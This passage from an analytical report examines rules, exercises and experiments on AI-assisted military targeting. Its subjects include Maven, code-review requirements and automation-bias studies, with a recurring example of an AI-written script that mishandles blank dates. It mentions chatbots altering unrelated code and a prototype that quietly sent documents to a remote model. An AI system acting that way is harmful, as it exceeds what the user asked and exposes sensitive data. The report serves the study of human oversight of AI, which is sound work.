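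The draft covers record-keeping better than the instruction does. The Department of Defense recommends saving the prompt, the model and the output, and linking them to the resulting version of the code. It also recommends that another person check the logic and the boundary conditions, meaning unusual inputs such as a blank date. Chatbots in an ordinary browser window are "not recommended" because they leave no record for a reviewer. The draft warns against "vibe" programming, in which someone keeps adjusting prompts until the result seems right. It leaves low-code and no-code tools, which junior staff are perhaps most likely to use, for a later document.

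The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, companion guidance for software teams, sets out six levels of autonomy. At level 0 the AI only gives advice, and at level 5 it can put changes into use by itself. Teams working with anything more sensitive than the lowest category of data should start at level 0 or 1. At level 1 the model drafts code and a person reviews it and applies it by hand, as an operator does when she reads a script in a chat window, copies it and runs it. The blank-date script could therefore have come from one of the most cautious levels, since the operator might have read the code without seeing the problem.

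Department of War guidance holds the person who reviews and approves AI-generated work accountable for it, while Instruction 8430.01 holds the developers accountable. If a private makes a script and a sergeant approves it, the sergeant is accountable under the guidance and the private under the instruction. The guidance also warns that experience in reviewing code may not carry over to reviewing AI output. When reviewers cannot keep up with the volume, their approval becomes "compliance theater".

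### Whether vetting is optional

The rules for software do not replace the checks on targets. In the 2018 edition of their targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs left vetting to the commander's discretion but required validation. A commander was expected to follow the doctrine but could depart from it in exceptional circumstances. That edition predates language models that can write useful code, so it has no special check for lists sorted by AI-written code.

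Although vetting was optional, staff still had a general duty of care. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a bold-type warning in the military's target development manual that failures of due diligence can have strategic consequences. But a duty to be diligent is harder to enforce than a duty to send every target for vetting. If nobody vetted the school in Minab, that alone did not break the 2018 doctrine.

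The public cannot tell whether vetting is still optional, because the 2018 edition is no longer in force and the Pentagon has not released the latest revision. That revision dates from April 2026, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the company SoftwareSeni about a Bloomberg report. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) supports the basic point that joint doctrine has changed, since the Air Force has updated its own targeting publication to match.

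According to SoftwareSeni, commanders would supervise AI-generated recommendations and could veto them, sometimes within seconds, instead of approving each engagement in advance. The evidence for so large a change is weak, because SoftwareSeni is a company summarizing a news report about an unreleased document. If its description is accurate, optional vetting would seldom happen in the fastest cases, because intelligence agencies could hardly review a target in seconds.

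### Directive 3000.09 and tools that are not weapons

The Department of Defense's best-known rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which leave the choice of target to a person. Designers must make sure the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The weapons must go through realistic testing, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use.

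The directive does not require a human "in the loop" for every strike, though people often think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the original version. The 2023 text kept the standard of human judgement without specifying how much judgement is appropriate.

Decision-support tools may fall outside the directive because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". When a script ranks target records, a person reads the list, another approves the strike, and an aircraft carries it out. On this view, the aircraft and its bomb are the weapon system, and the script is not part of it. The same ranking function might be covered if a manufacturer built it into a missile launcher's controls.

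CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would recognise how much software can determine before anyone fires. But the definition would need a limit, because if it covered every program that affects a target list, it would also cover the spreadsheet an analyst used before she had a script.

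Even if included, a tool that left the choice of target to a person would presumably avoid the senior review, because the Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. The tool would still need realistic testing, and the relevant staff would have to be able to audit and explain its data sources. For a script that treats blank dates as today's date, those duties would probably help more than approval by three officials who would never see the code.

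Congress is considering a similar extension. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover planning tools. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved separate rules that would require systems to log target-selection data and logic. Such logs could preserve the faulty rule and the 400 records it sorted, but only if the final law covered software outside the weapon itself.

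The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version was public by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest available. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it reportedly did with the targeting doctrine.

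NATO, which has its own version of Maven, has more general public rules. In 2021 its members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. Apart from lawfulness, they closely match the five principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and repeats in Directive 3000.09. The NATO principles apply to all AI, not just weapons, so they can cover decision-support software. They include no procedure for reviewing code, and the traceability principle does not specify whether an analyst must save her prompt.

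### Training for Maven users

The Army has announced an eight-hour course for soldiers who will operate Maven. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, describes it as hands-on, standardised and focused on practical use in operations. In March 2026 instructors at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas were still developing the course and had just finished a week of sessions for future trainers. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said the Army was fielding the system "so fast" that it had to deliver training as quickly as possible.

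Eight hours of training may be enough for an experienced targeting analyst to learn a new interface, especially with a colleague nearby to answer questions. It could not make a newcomer a targeting specialist and teach her to check code as well. The announcement does not mention a test or make the course a condition of getting an account. No public Pentagon-wide document sets a minimum number of training hours for Maven users.

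Another planned course is more relevant to targeting scripts. The Army's Data Academy, which teaches staff about data and AI, is helping to develop a technical "Low-Code/No-Code Builders Course" for Maven, to be taught online and in person. Stenson doesn't give its length or syllabus. A useful version would have students build a filter and then test it on records with blank dates, duplicate names and old coordinates. Without exercises like these, students could learn to build tools faster without getting better at checking them.

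The Army also plans to teach Maven to more senior people. It will be part of the core curriculum of the Command and General Staff Officers Course, which prepares majors and other mid-career officers for staff and command jobs, and will also be taught at the School of Advanced Military Studies and the School for Command Preparation. Many of these officers will later supervise operators or approve strikes. They may ask better questions about a list if they learn how a function can go wrong, but the stated goal is proficiency with the systems that operational units use.

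The Army intends to combine all this into one training plan when it makes Maven a system of record, an official long-term programme. The military certifies the analyst who measures coordinates for a precision weapon, but no published rule currently requires similar certification for the person whose script selects the records that analyst sees.

### The rules side by side

| Document | Requirement | Whom it binds | What it leaves uncovered |
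|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 8430.01, Department of War | Review all AI-written code; a person must approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions | All parts of the Pentagon | "Safety-critical" has no definition, and a one-off script may never join a codebase |
| The same instruction | Record the models, versions and significant datasets behind the software | Software teams | Prompts, and the target lists a script produced |
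| The same instruction | Train people in the risks of AI-written code | "Appropriate" members of development teams | Analysts outside those teams; no minimum hours |
| Low-code memo, U.S. Army | Approve and monitor the security of each platform | Army platform and application owners | Whether an individual application gives correct answers |
| Draft coding guidance, Department of Defense | Do not let AI write executable logic tied to weapons or kinetic effects | Nobody; it is advice | Low-code and no-code tools; whether a target list is "tied to" kinetic effects |
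| Workflow guidance, Department of War | Set the AI's autonomy for each task; the approving reviewer is accountable | Nobody; it is advice for software teams | Scripts that analysts make outside those teams |
| Joint targeting doctrine, 2018 edition | Validate targets; vet them if the commander chooses | US joint forces, until the 2024 edition replaced it | Scripts that sort target records; the current rule on vetting is not public |
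| Directive 3000.09, Department of Defense | Allow human judgement, test realistically and train operators | Those who develop, buy or use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Software that is not a weapon system |
| Maven operator course, as Stenson describes it | Eight hours of hands-on teaching, still in development in March 2026 | Intended for Army operators; no public rule makes it a condition of access | Checking code, unless the separate builders' course teaches it |
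| NATO's 2021 principles | Keep humans responsible and AI traceable | NATO and its members, as a political commitment | Procedures for reviewing code or training staff |

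## What exercises and trials measured

Most published data on AI in targeting come from military exercises and small trials, which usually measured how fast a team worked or how many people it needed. Fewer measured accuracy, and none tested a targeting script that a lightly trained operator had made with AI.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps has practised targeting with Maven since 2020. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which she describes as widely considered the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq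 cell.

The exercises follow the targeting process from start to finish, beginning with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets, so they cover most of what a real cell does. But Probasco does not define performance, which could mean targets per day, minutes from detection to firing, or the share of strikes that hit the right target. She gives no target count for either cell and no error rate. She was writing about how the Army and its contractors built the system, and thought the details of its use were unsuitable for publication.

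Her evidence was interviews, a visit to one development exercise in June 2023, and data from the corps, which was a formal partner in the research. Outsiders can't check the result, though it may well be right. Accuracy figures probably exist, because a contractor called MORSE tested the system continuously during development.

Later accounts repeat the comparison between the 20 people and the Iraq cell without adding a measurement. CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, date it to 2022 and cite only Probasco's earlier paper. Army Times, in *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, restates matching the Iraq cell's performance as managing "the same workload", a more specific claim. In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA),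 which ran much of Project Maven, said the 20 people could "match and even exceed" the Iraq cell (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

The comparison also spans twenty years. The staff of 2003 had older satellites, networks and databases, so some of the saving would probably have come without any AI. They were also fighting a war. To isolate the effect of Maven, the corps would have to give the same targets to similar teams with and without the software, and measure both speed and mistakes.

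No one reported how experienced the 20 people were, either. Probasco does not give their ranks or training, but she does describe a lot of support. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers and taught them to use the system. Colleagues of the officer in charge, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, described him as one of the best artillerymen in the country. Soldiers noticed when a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and the developers improved it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. Someone new to the work, using a script she had made alone that morning, might not notice such a drop and would have no engineer to ask.

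### Eighty targets an hour

In Katrina Manson's article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg Businessweek, February 2024), the corps targeting officer who kept pressing "accept" said he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on an interview with Manson, adds that he was sceptical of the system at first and could see little information about why it had flagged a target.

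Signing off on 80 targets an hour means one every 45 seconds, and 30 an hour means one every two minutes. Both numbers are one man's estimate, and "as many as" suggests that 80 was his rate in a fast hour. It is unclear what signing off involved. It could have meant agreeing that the object in a yellow box was a truck, which can take a few seconds, or checking who had used the truck that week, which could take all day. The estimate does not include how many targets he rejected, how many of his approvals were right, or how long other people had spent on each target before he saw it.

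Suppose one in every twenty targets he let through was wrong, at either speed. He would then pass three wrong targets every two hours without Maven and eight with it. If the list of targets were fixed, he would make the same number of mistakes in total, only sooner. In practice, a faster team may well get a longer list and so make more mistakes.

Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets they dismiss as well as targets they choose. At the officer's best speed, 13 of the 20 people in a cell would have to do nothing else. A single approver would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. The plan works only if software decides most of the easy cases or people decide on targets in batches.

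In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open at the corps' base in North Carolina, and the system took 743 minutes to pass the target to a Marine missile unit. A general quoted by Army Times said the corps later cut this to less than a minute. The improvement matters because a tank that has had twelve hours to drive away is hard to hit. However, the figure covers only sending the target, a step that doesn't require anyone to check anything.

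*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) cites an NGA official who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding language models had raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media also gives the figures 1,000 and 5,000, but for targets the system could "process". The difference matters because hitting 5,000 targets takes thousands of bombs and missiles as well as software. Neither account includes the number of targets that were correct.

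### How often the software was right

In 2024 figures that are still cited, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. The figures appear in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg report. Tech Brew attributes them to testing by the US military and gives telling a truck from a tree as an example of correct identification. The tests therefore covered image recognition, but not language models, scripts or whether a correctly labelled truck was a lawful target.

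Neither account gives the number of images, the types of object or what counted as a correct answer. A figure of 60% could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 trucks in the images and missed the other 40, or that 40 of every 100 objects it labelled as trucks were something else. False labels are the greater danger to civilians, and a single percentage doesn't show how many there were.

Maven also did worse outside deserts, where most of its training images were taken, according to the newsletter. Years earlier, Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* had put the first algorithm at about 80 per cent on people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began. Kraus, by contrast, describes detections in the early deployments as wrong more than half the time. The testers were probably using different pictures, objects and definitions, since the software presumably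 didn't get worse between those trials and 2024.

The 60 per cent figure is out of date for Maven today. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the NGA now lists better accuracy among Maven's achievements and says its models "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. That is plausible after years of progress in image recognition, but the agency gives no numbers. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth called telling combatants from non-combatants the most vital thing in targeting. He then proposed to judge the year by the models' speed, and reported that their delays had fallen by 80 per cent. He also announced that the NGA had accredited its first two AI models under new standards, including one for Maven, but did not give their scores.

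### Newer trials that scored the answers

The Air Force has published better measurements, though for writing battle plans rather than identifying targets. In its 2025 DASH experiments, military staff and AI tools worked on the same problems. In the second experiment, both had to plan how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Freedberg, in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The tools were about 400 times faster per plan.

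Not all of the AI plans would have worked. Freedberg's article in Breaking Defense (2025) compares the errors to choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, which takes expertise to spot. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten plans, checking them all takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three plans of their own. The tool would still offer more choice, but it would no longer save time.

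AI performed much better in the third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and judges considered 48 per cent of them workable. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written for the Air Force, Henley (2026) reports that the best AI tool took less than a minute and that judges considered 97 per cent of its plans workable. The organisers saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce.

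The Air Force experiment is strong evidence that a good tool can beat people at a planning task, and it may help people with little training most. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal work. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and under pressure people forgot parts of it. A tool that keeps all 20 pages in view would help someone like that airman.

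But the company behind the winning tool had first standardised the figures, adjusted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. In the blank-date case, such preparation would have meant dealing with the empty fields before the script ran. The 97 per cent was also the best tool's score, and the Air Force did not publish scores for the rest. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing such plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process.

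A much smaller trial shows that researchers can easily record speed and accuracy together. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), four Brazilian air force analysts and a language model answered the same ten questions about doctrine. Three analysts got everything right, in 23 to 42 minutes. The fastest analyst was also the least accurate, with eight correct answers in 15 minutes. The model also got eight right, in seven minutes. It was a small, fairly old model in its fastest mode, so a current one would probably do better. With only four people and ten questions, the trial proves little.

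### A cadet builds a program

The closest public parallel to a junior operator writing her own targeting script is a training project at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre in Massachusetts. Joshua Lynch, an Air Force cadet who had never programmed, wanted to see whether he could build a working application by telling chatbots what he needed. He planned for it to help a tactical team recognise targets, manage surveillance and communications, and carry out autonomous strikes, with less harm to bystanders.

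Lynch worked on it for three months with paid versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, mostly by typing into an ordinary chat window. He also took several courses on AI. His mentor, Laura Niss, a member of the laboratory's technical staff, helped him and studied how his view of the chatbots changed. The laboratory does not report how much of the code she checked.

The chatbots often changed parts of the program unrelated to his request. He learned to break problems into small pieces, ask clear questions and bring conversations back to the point. Working around the tools' limits took up most of the project. He found them helpful as tutors, but noticed mistakes on subjects he knew well, which suggests he was missing others on less familiar subjects.

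Lynch eventually dropped the battlefield functions. His finished prototype, made with Google's AI Studio, analysed tactical maps and drafted mission-planning documents. It worked, and Niss was impressed, but it was not secure enough for its intended use. Lynch thought the program read documents on his own computer, but it was sending them to a Gemini model. With real mission plans, this could have been a serious leak. The output would have looked the same either way, so he could not have found the problem by reading it.

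Coding tools have improved since, and the laboratory says that developers now normally use AI built into their programming software rather than a chat window. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who used the same Google product to make an application for managing school trips, without expert help. The tool still made significant mistakes, but she succeeded by writing a detailed specification, testing the result and having the bugs corrected. She also knew how school trips work, so she could tell when the application was wrong. An operator who knows the records can check a sorting rule in the same way, but she can't tell from her desk whether a depot has become a market.

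Niss concluded that such tools can help people without technical training show specialists what they need. In a targeting cell, an analyst could build a rough version of a filter, which a programmer would rebuild and test before anyone used it on real targets. This would be slower than running the analyst's version directly, and it would require a programmer with time to spare. The laboratory names code review as the remaining bottleneck.

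Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, said that professional developers there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it goes into use, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. The rejected code was not necessarily all faulty, because developers also reject suggestions that are clumsy, duplicate something or don't fit the rest of a program. Mrozowski did not break down the reasons for rejection or say how many faults remained in the 30 per cent that developers kept.

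The figure is more useful as a sign of how carefully people review. Kevin Walsh, a director at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress, told the same conference that he likes rejection rates as a measure because a team that accepts everything will end up with "some ugly code". An operator who can't read code will usually accept a script as soon as it runs. Rejection rates would also help in judging the officer who approved 80 targets an hour. His speed would look much less worrying if he had rejected another 40 in that time than if he had rejected none.

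### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of these tools argue that software should search, copy and sort so that people can concentrate on decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make this case for planning air operations, where staff now spend hours on mechanical work in spreadsheets and slides. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data. If software halved that time, they could spend about half of their working day on analysis instead of 3 per cent.

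Automation may also make targeting safer. People get tired and copy numbers wrongly, and Cukor hoped that AI would reduce the mistakes in which American forces killed civilians, allies and their own troops. Whitworth said that an NGA office that sorts messages about dangers to shipping made 35 per cent fewer data-entry errors after automating part of the work. Sorting these messages is very different from choosing targets, but it is quite similar to what many targeting scripts would do.

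Commanders decide whether the saved time goes into judgement. With Maven, the officer in Manson's article could have signed off on his usual 30 targets in 22 and a half minutes and used the rest of the hour to look again at the doubtful ones. The commonly quoted figure of 80 targets an hour assumes that he spent all the saved time on more approvals. In the Scarlet Dragon comparison, the saving appears as 1,980 fewer staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favour these systems but list pressure to cut people and time among the risks. They also warn that officers may stop double-checking information because they assume the software has already checked it. The next step is to test how people behave when they review AI output, which controlled studies can do better than exercises.

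### What exercises cannot show about war

Exercises are a good place to measure accuracy because the organisers place the targets themselves, such as an inflatable tank in a field, and can check whether the software found them. In a war, it may take weeks to learn whether a building was a depot, and sometimes nobody finds out. However, the public results from Scarlet Dragon are mostly about speed.

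A good score may not carry over to a new place. Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that when the Americans set up a cell to help Ukraine in early 2022, their algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. Staff gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, which was possible partly because long columns of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv gave them plenty of examples. An enemy who hides vehicles in barns or sets out decoys would supply fewer examples. Even the DASH experiments included weather only when an organiser announced one of its effects, such as an airfield closing.

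Cukor concluded that the military had to use AI in real wars before it was reliable, because the AI could improve, and soldiers could learn when to trust it, only through such use. Manson calls this one of his most controversial decisions. The algorithms did improve in Ukraine, which supports the first of his reasons. But the people harmed by errors during this learning include civilians who never agreed to take part.

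Exercises are also short, and the staff are prepared for them. The third DASH experiment lasted two weeks. A war can last for months, while trained people rotate out, new users arrive and company engineers have other units to help. Staff who check every record carefully in the first few days may not still be doing so two months later.

Speed in an exercise does not predict success in a war. Bateman and Manson discuss how the Pentagon put too much faith in numbers such as body counts in past conflicts, although winning depends on much more than hitting targets quickly. A daily total of targets struck also includes any that were mistakes.

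The Army could make its exercises a better test of targeting scripts. Organisers could add old records with blank dates and a few sites that have changed hands to the practice database, then ask junior staff to build their own filters with AI. They could count how many of the planted records reached the approver and compare that number with the result from a team that sorted the same records by hand.

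## What experiments and surveys show about people checking AI output

Planting faulty records in an exercise would measure how well a team checks a machine's work. Psychologists have run simpler versions of that test since the 1990s, and several groups have used military scenarios in the past few years. In a typical experiment, a person makes a judgement, gets advice that may be wrong, and then decides whether to revise the judgement.

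Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. People show it when they act on wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it right.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both cost lives. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The American Patriot missile system's automated identification failed, and its crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite mistake in 1988. The combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but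 the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Distrusting everything the software produces is therefore not a safe way to review it either.

### A little knowledge of AI

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's from the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these ten rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch. The researchers described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was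 right, so it was wrong about half the time.

People with the least background in AI switched in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent among those with the most. The measure of background combines a short quiz, how much people had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or used AI applications. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete beginners are wary of AI, and people with a lot of experience know where it fails.

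The peak was close to the average score, so the people most easily swayed knew about as much as a typical respondent. Someone who has just taken a short course on an AI tool may be as easily swayed. But the survey only measured what people already knew, so it cannot show that a short course makes anyone easier to sway.

These results call for caution for two other reasons. Only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the findings about top scorers rest on a very small group. Switching was also not always a mistake, since about half the advice was right.

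A bigger problem is that most participants could not do the task. They got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and guessing would have got 50. People who are guessing lose little by following advice. Participants who got every practice round right switched their answers in 18 per cent of the AI rounds, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Being good at the task seems to have protected people about as much as knowing a lot about AI did.

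The survey also gives a rough idea of the effect of pressure. People switched three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which allowed less time. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, when people may have been tired or bored, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

### Advice at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants saw eight pictures of places in succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that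 mistakes could kill children.

The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 people, and 67.3 per cent of the time in the second, which had 423. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before they heard from the robot to 53.8 per cent after it disagreed with them. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

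The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but the warning evidently did not help much. Its appearance hardly mattered either, which suggests that a plain text interface can also mislead an operator. In the second experiment, people reversed their decisions 67.9 per cent of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box.

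Holbrook and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their answers. Confidence rose by about 16 percentage points when the robot happened to agree, although its agreement carried no information. A targeting team could make the same mistake if it took a match between two lists as confirmation without checking whether both came from the same database.

These reversal rates are not directly comparable with the much lower 25 per cent in the aircraft survey, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn counted every round with advice. In the aircraft survey, random advice would have contradicted people about half the time. If almost nobody switched when the adviser agreed, the overall rate of 25 per cent means that people switched in about half of the disagreements.

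The memory task was also unusual because participants could not check their answers. The symbol was no longer visible, and the researchers never told them which answers were right. Real analysts can sometimes open another image or ask a colleague. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. They designed it as a simple substitute that people would take seriously. The task shows how people treat a machine's assessment when they are unsure and have no other information.

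*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, from 2020, shows the same thing with even less information. Participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist, and almost nobody chose person C. When the researchers told another group that an AI had picked C, 35 per cent agreed, and some said they did so because AI does not make mistakes. Fewer people would probably give that reason today, after several years of using chatbots that make things up.

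### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for soldiers, because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. To test this, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

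In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI less often than the civilians did, in 3.9 per cent of rounds compared with 9.0 per cent. The totals behind both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

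Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. The academy teaches all its cadets about AI and about decisions in war. The cadets were less likely than the civilians to believe AI is more accurate than people, and more likely to worry about its dangers. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

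But West Point selects its cadets, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They also got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of that difference, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. To find out whether training works, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of a group and test everyone.

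Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was more common than bias. That figure is probably much weaker evidence of aversion than it seems. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or about 519 rounds in total. The published comparison uses 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Such a cadet would have kept her answer and been counted as rejecting the advice.

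The same point makes the cadets' resistance to wrong advice look better. Wrong advice always contradicts someone who has identified the aircraft correctly, but it often matches the answer of someone who has guessed wrong. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, the civilians gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one about 35 per cent of the time, and the cadets about 10 per cent. These rough estimates suggest that civilians are a poor guide to how often trained soldiers give way.

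The findings may still be a fair guide to what makes people defer to AI, such as uncertainty, difficulty and lack of skill. The cadets are an imperfect substitute for the staff of a targeting cell. They resemble lightly trained officers in that they are about the right age and most have never worked on a real target, but enlisted analysts have had a different education. Kahn and colleagues want sergeants, older officers and other services tested too.

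The conditions differ even more than the people. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, and nobody had been awake all night or had a superior waiting for the list. Participants in both the aircraft and the memory experiments gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas Maven shows its yellow box and label first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive AI advice, or showing the advice only on request, because similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. If thinking first does reduce overtrust, people who see the label first will probably defer to it more than these participants did.

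The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than a good tool's would be, which could have made people more suspicious, at least where they could tell it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose tool has been right for three months has good reason to trust it, and so may not notice when it makes an error.

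### Israeli personnel and the effect of explanations

The largest experiments with military participants suggest the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) is a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

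Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias. Participants in the study were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He thinks legal scholars have repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp AI targets so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without being tested. He also warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

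It is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but it does not show whether they check either one well enough. If half of the proposed strikes were mistaken, and people approved 80 per cent of those from officers and 70 per cent of those from software, they would show algorithm aversion but could still approve most of the mistakes. To measure automation bias directly, researchers need recommendations that they know are wrong, as in the aircraft task.

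The result also depends on the setting. The participants knew the recommendation came from an AI, and they were shown the possible deaths. The operator who sorts 400 records by date sees no casualty estimate. The approver may see an ordinary list with no sign that software made it, in which case aversion to algorithms can't affect the decision.

When the Israeli participants got more detail about a recommendation, the gap between the software and the officers disappeared. According to the abstract, explanation reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. That is an improvement if the recommendation is right and people had been too suspicious of it. If the recommendation is wrong, the value of the detail depends on its source. In the blank-date case, an explanation reading "site checked 0 days ago" would have made the mistake more convincing, while one showing the empty field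 in the original record would have exposed it.

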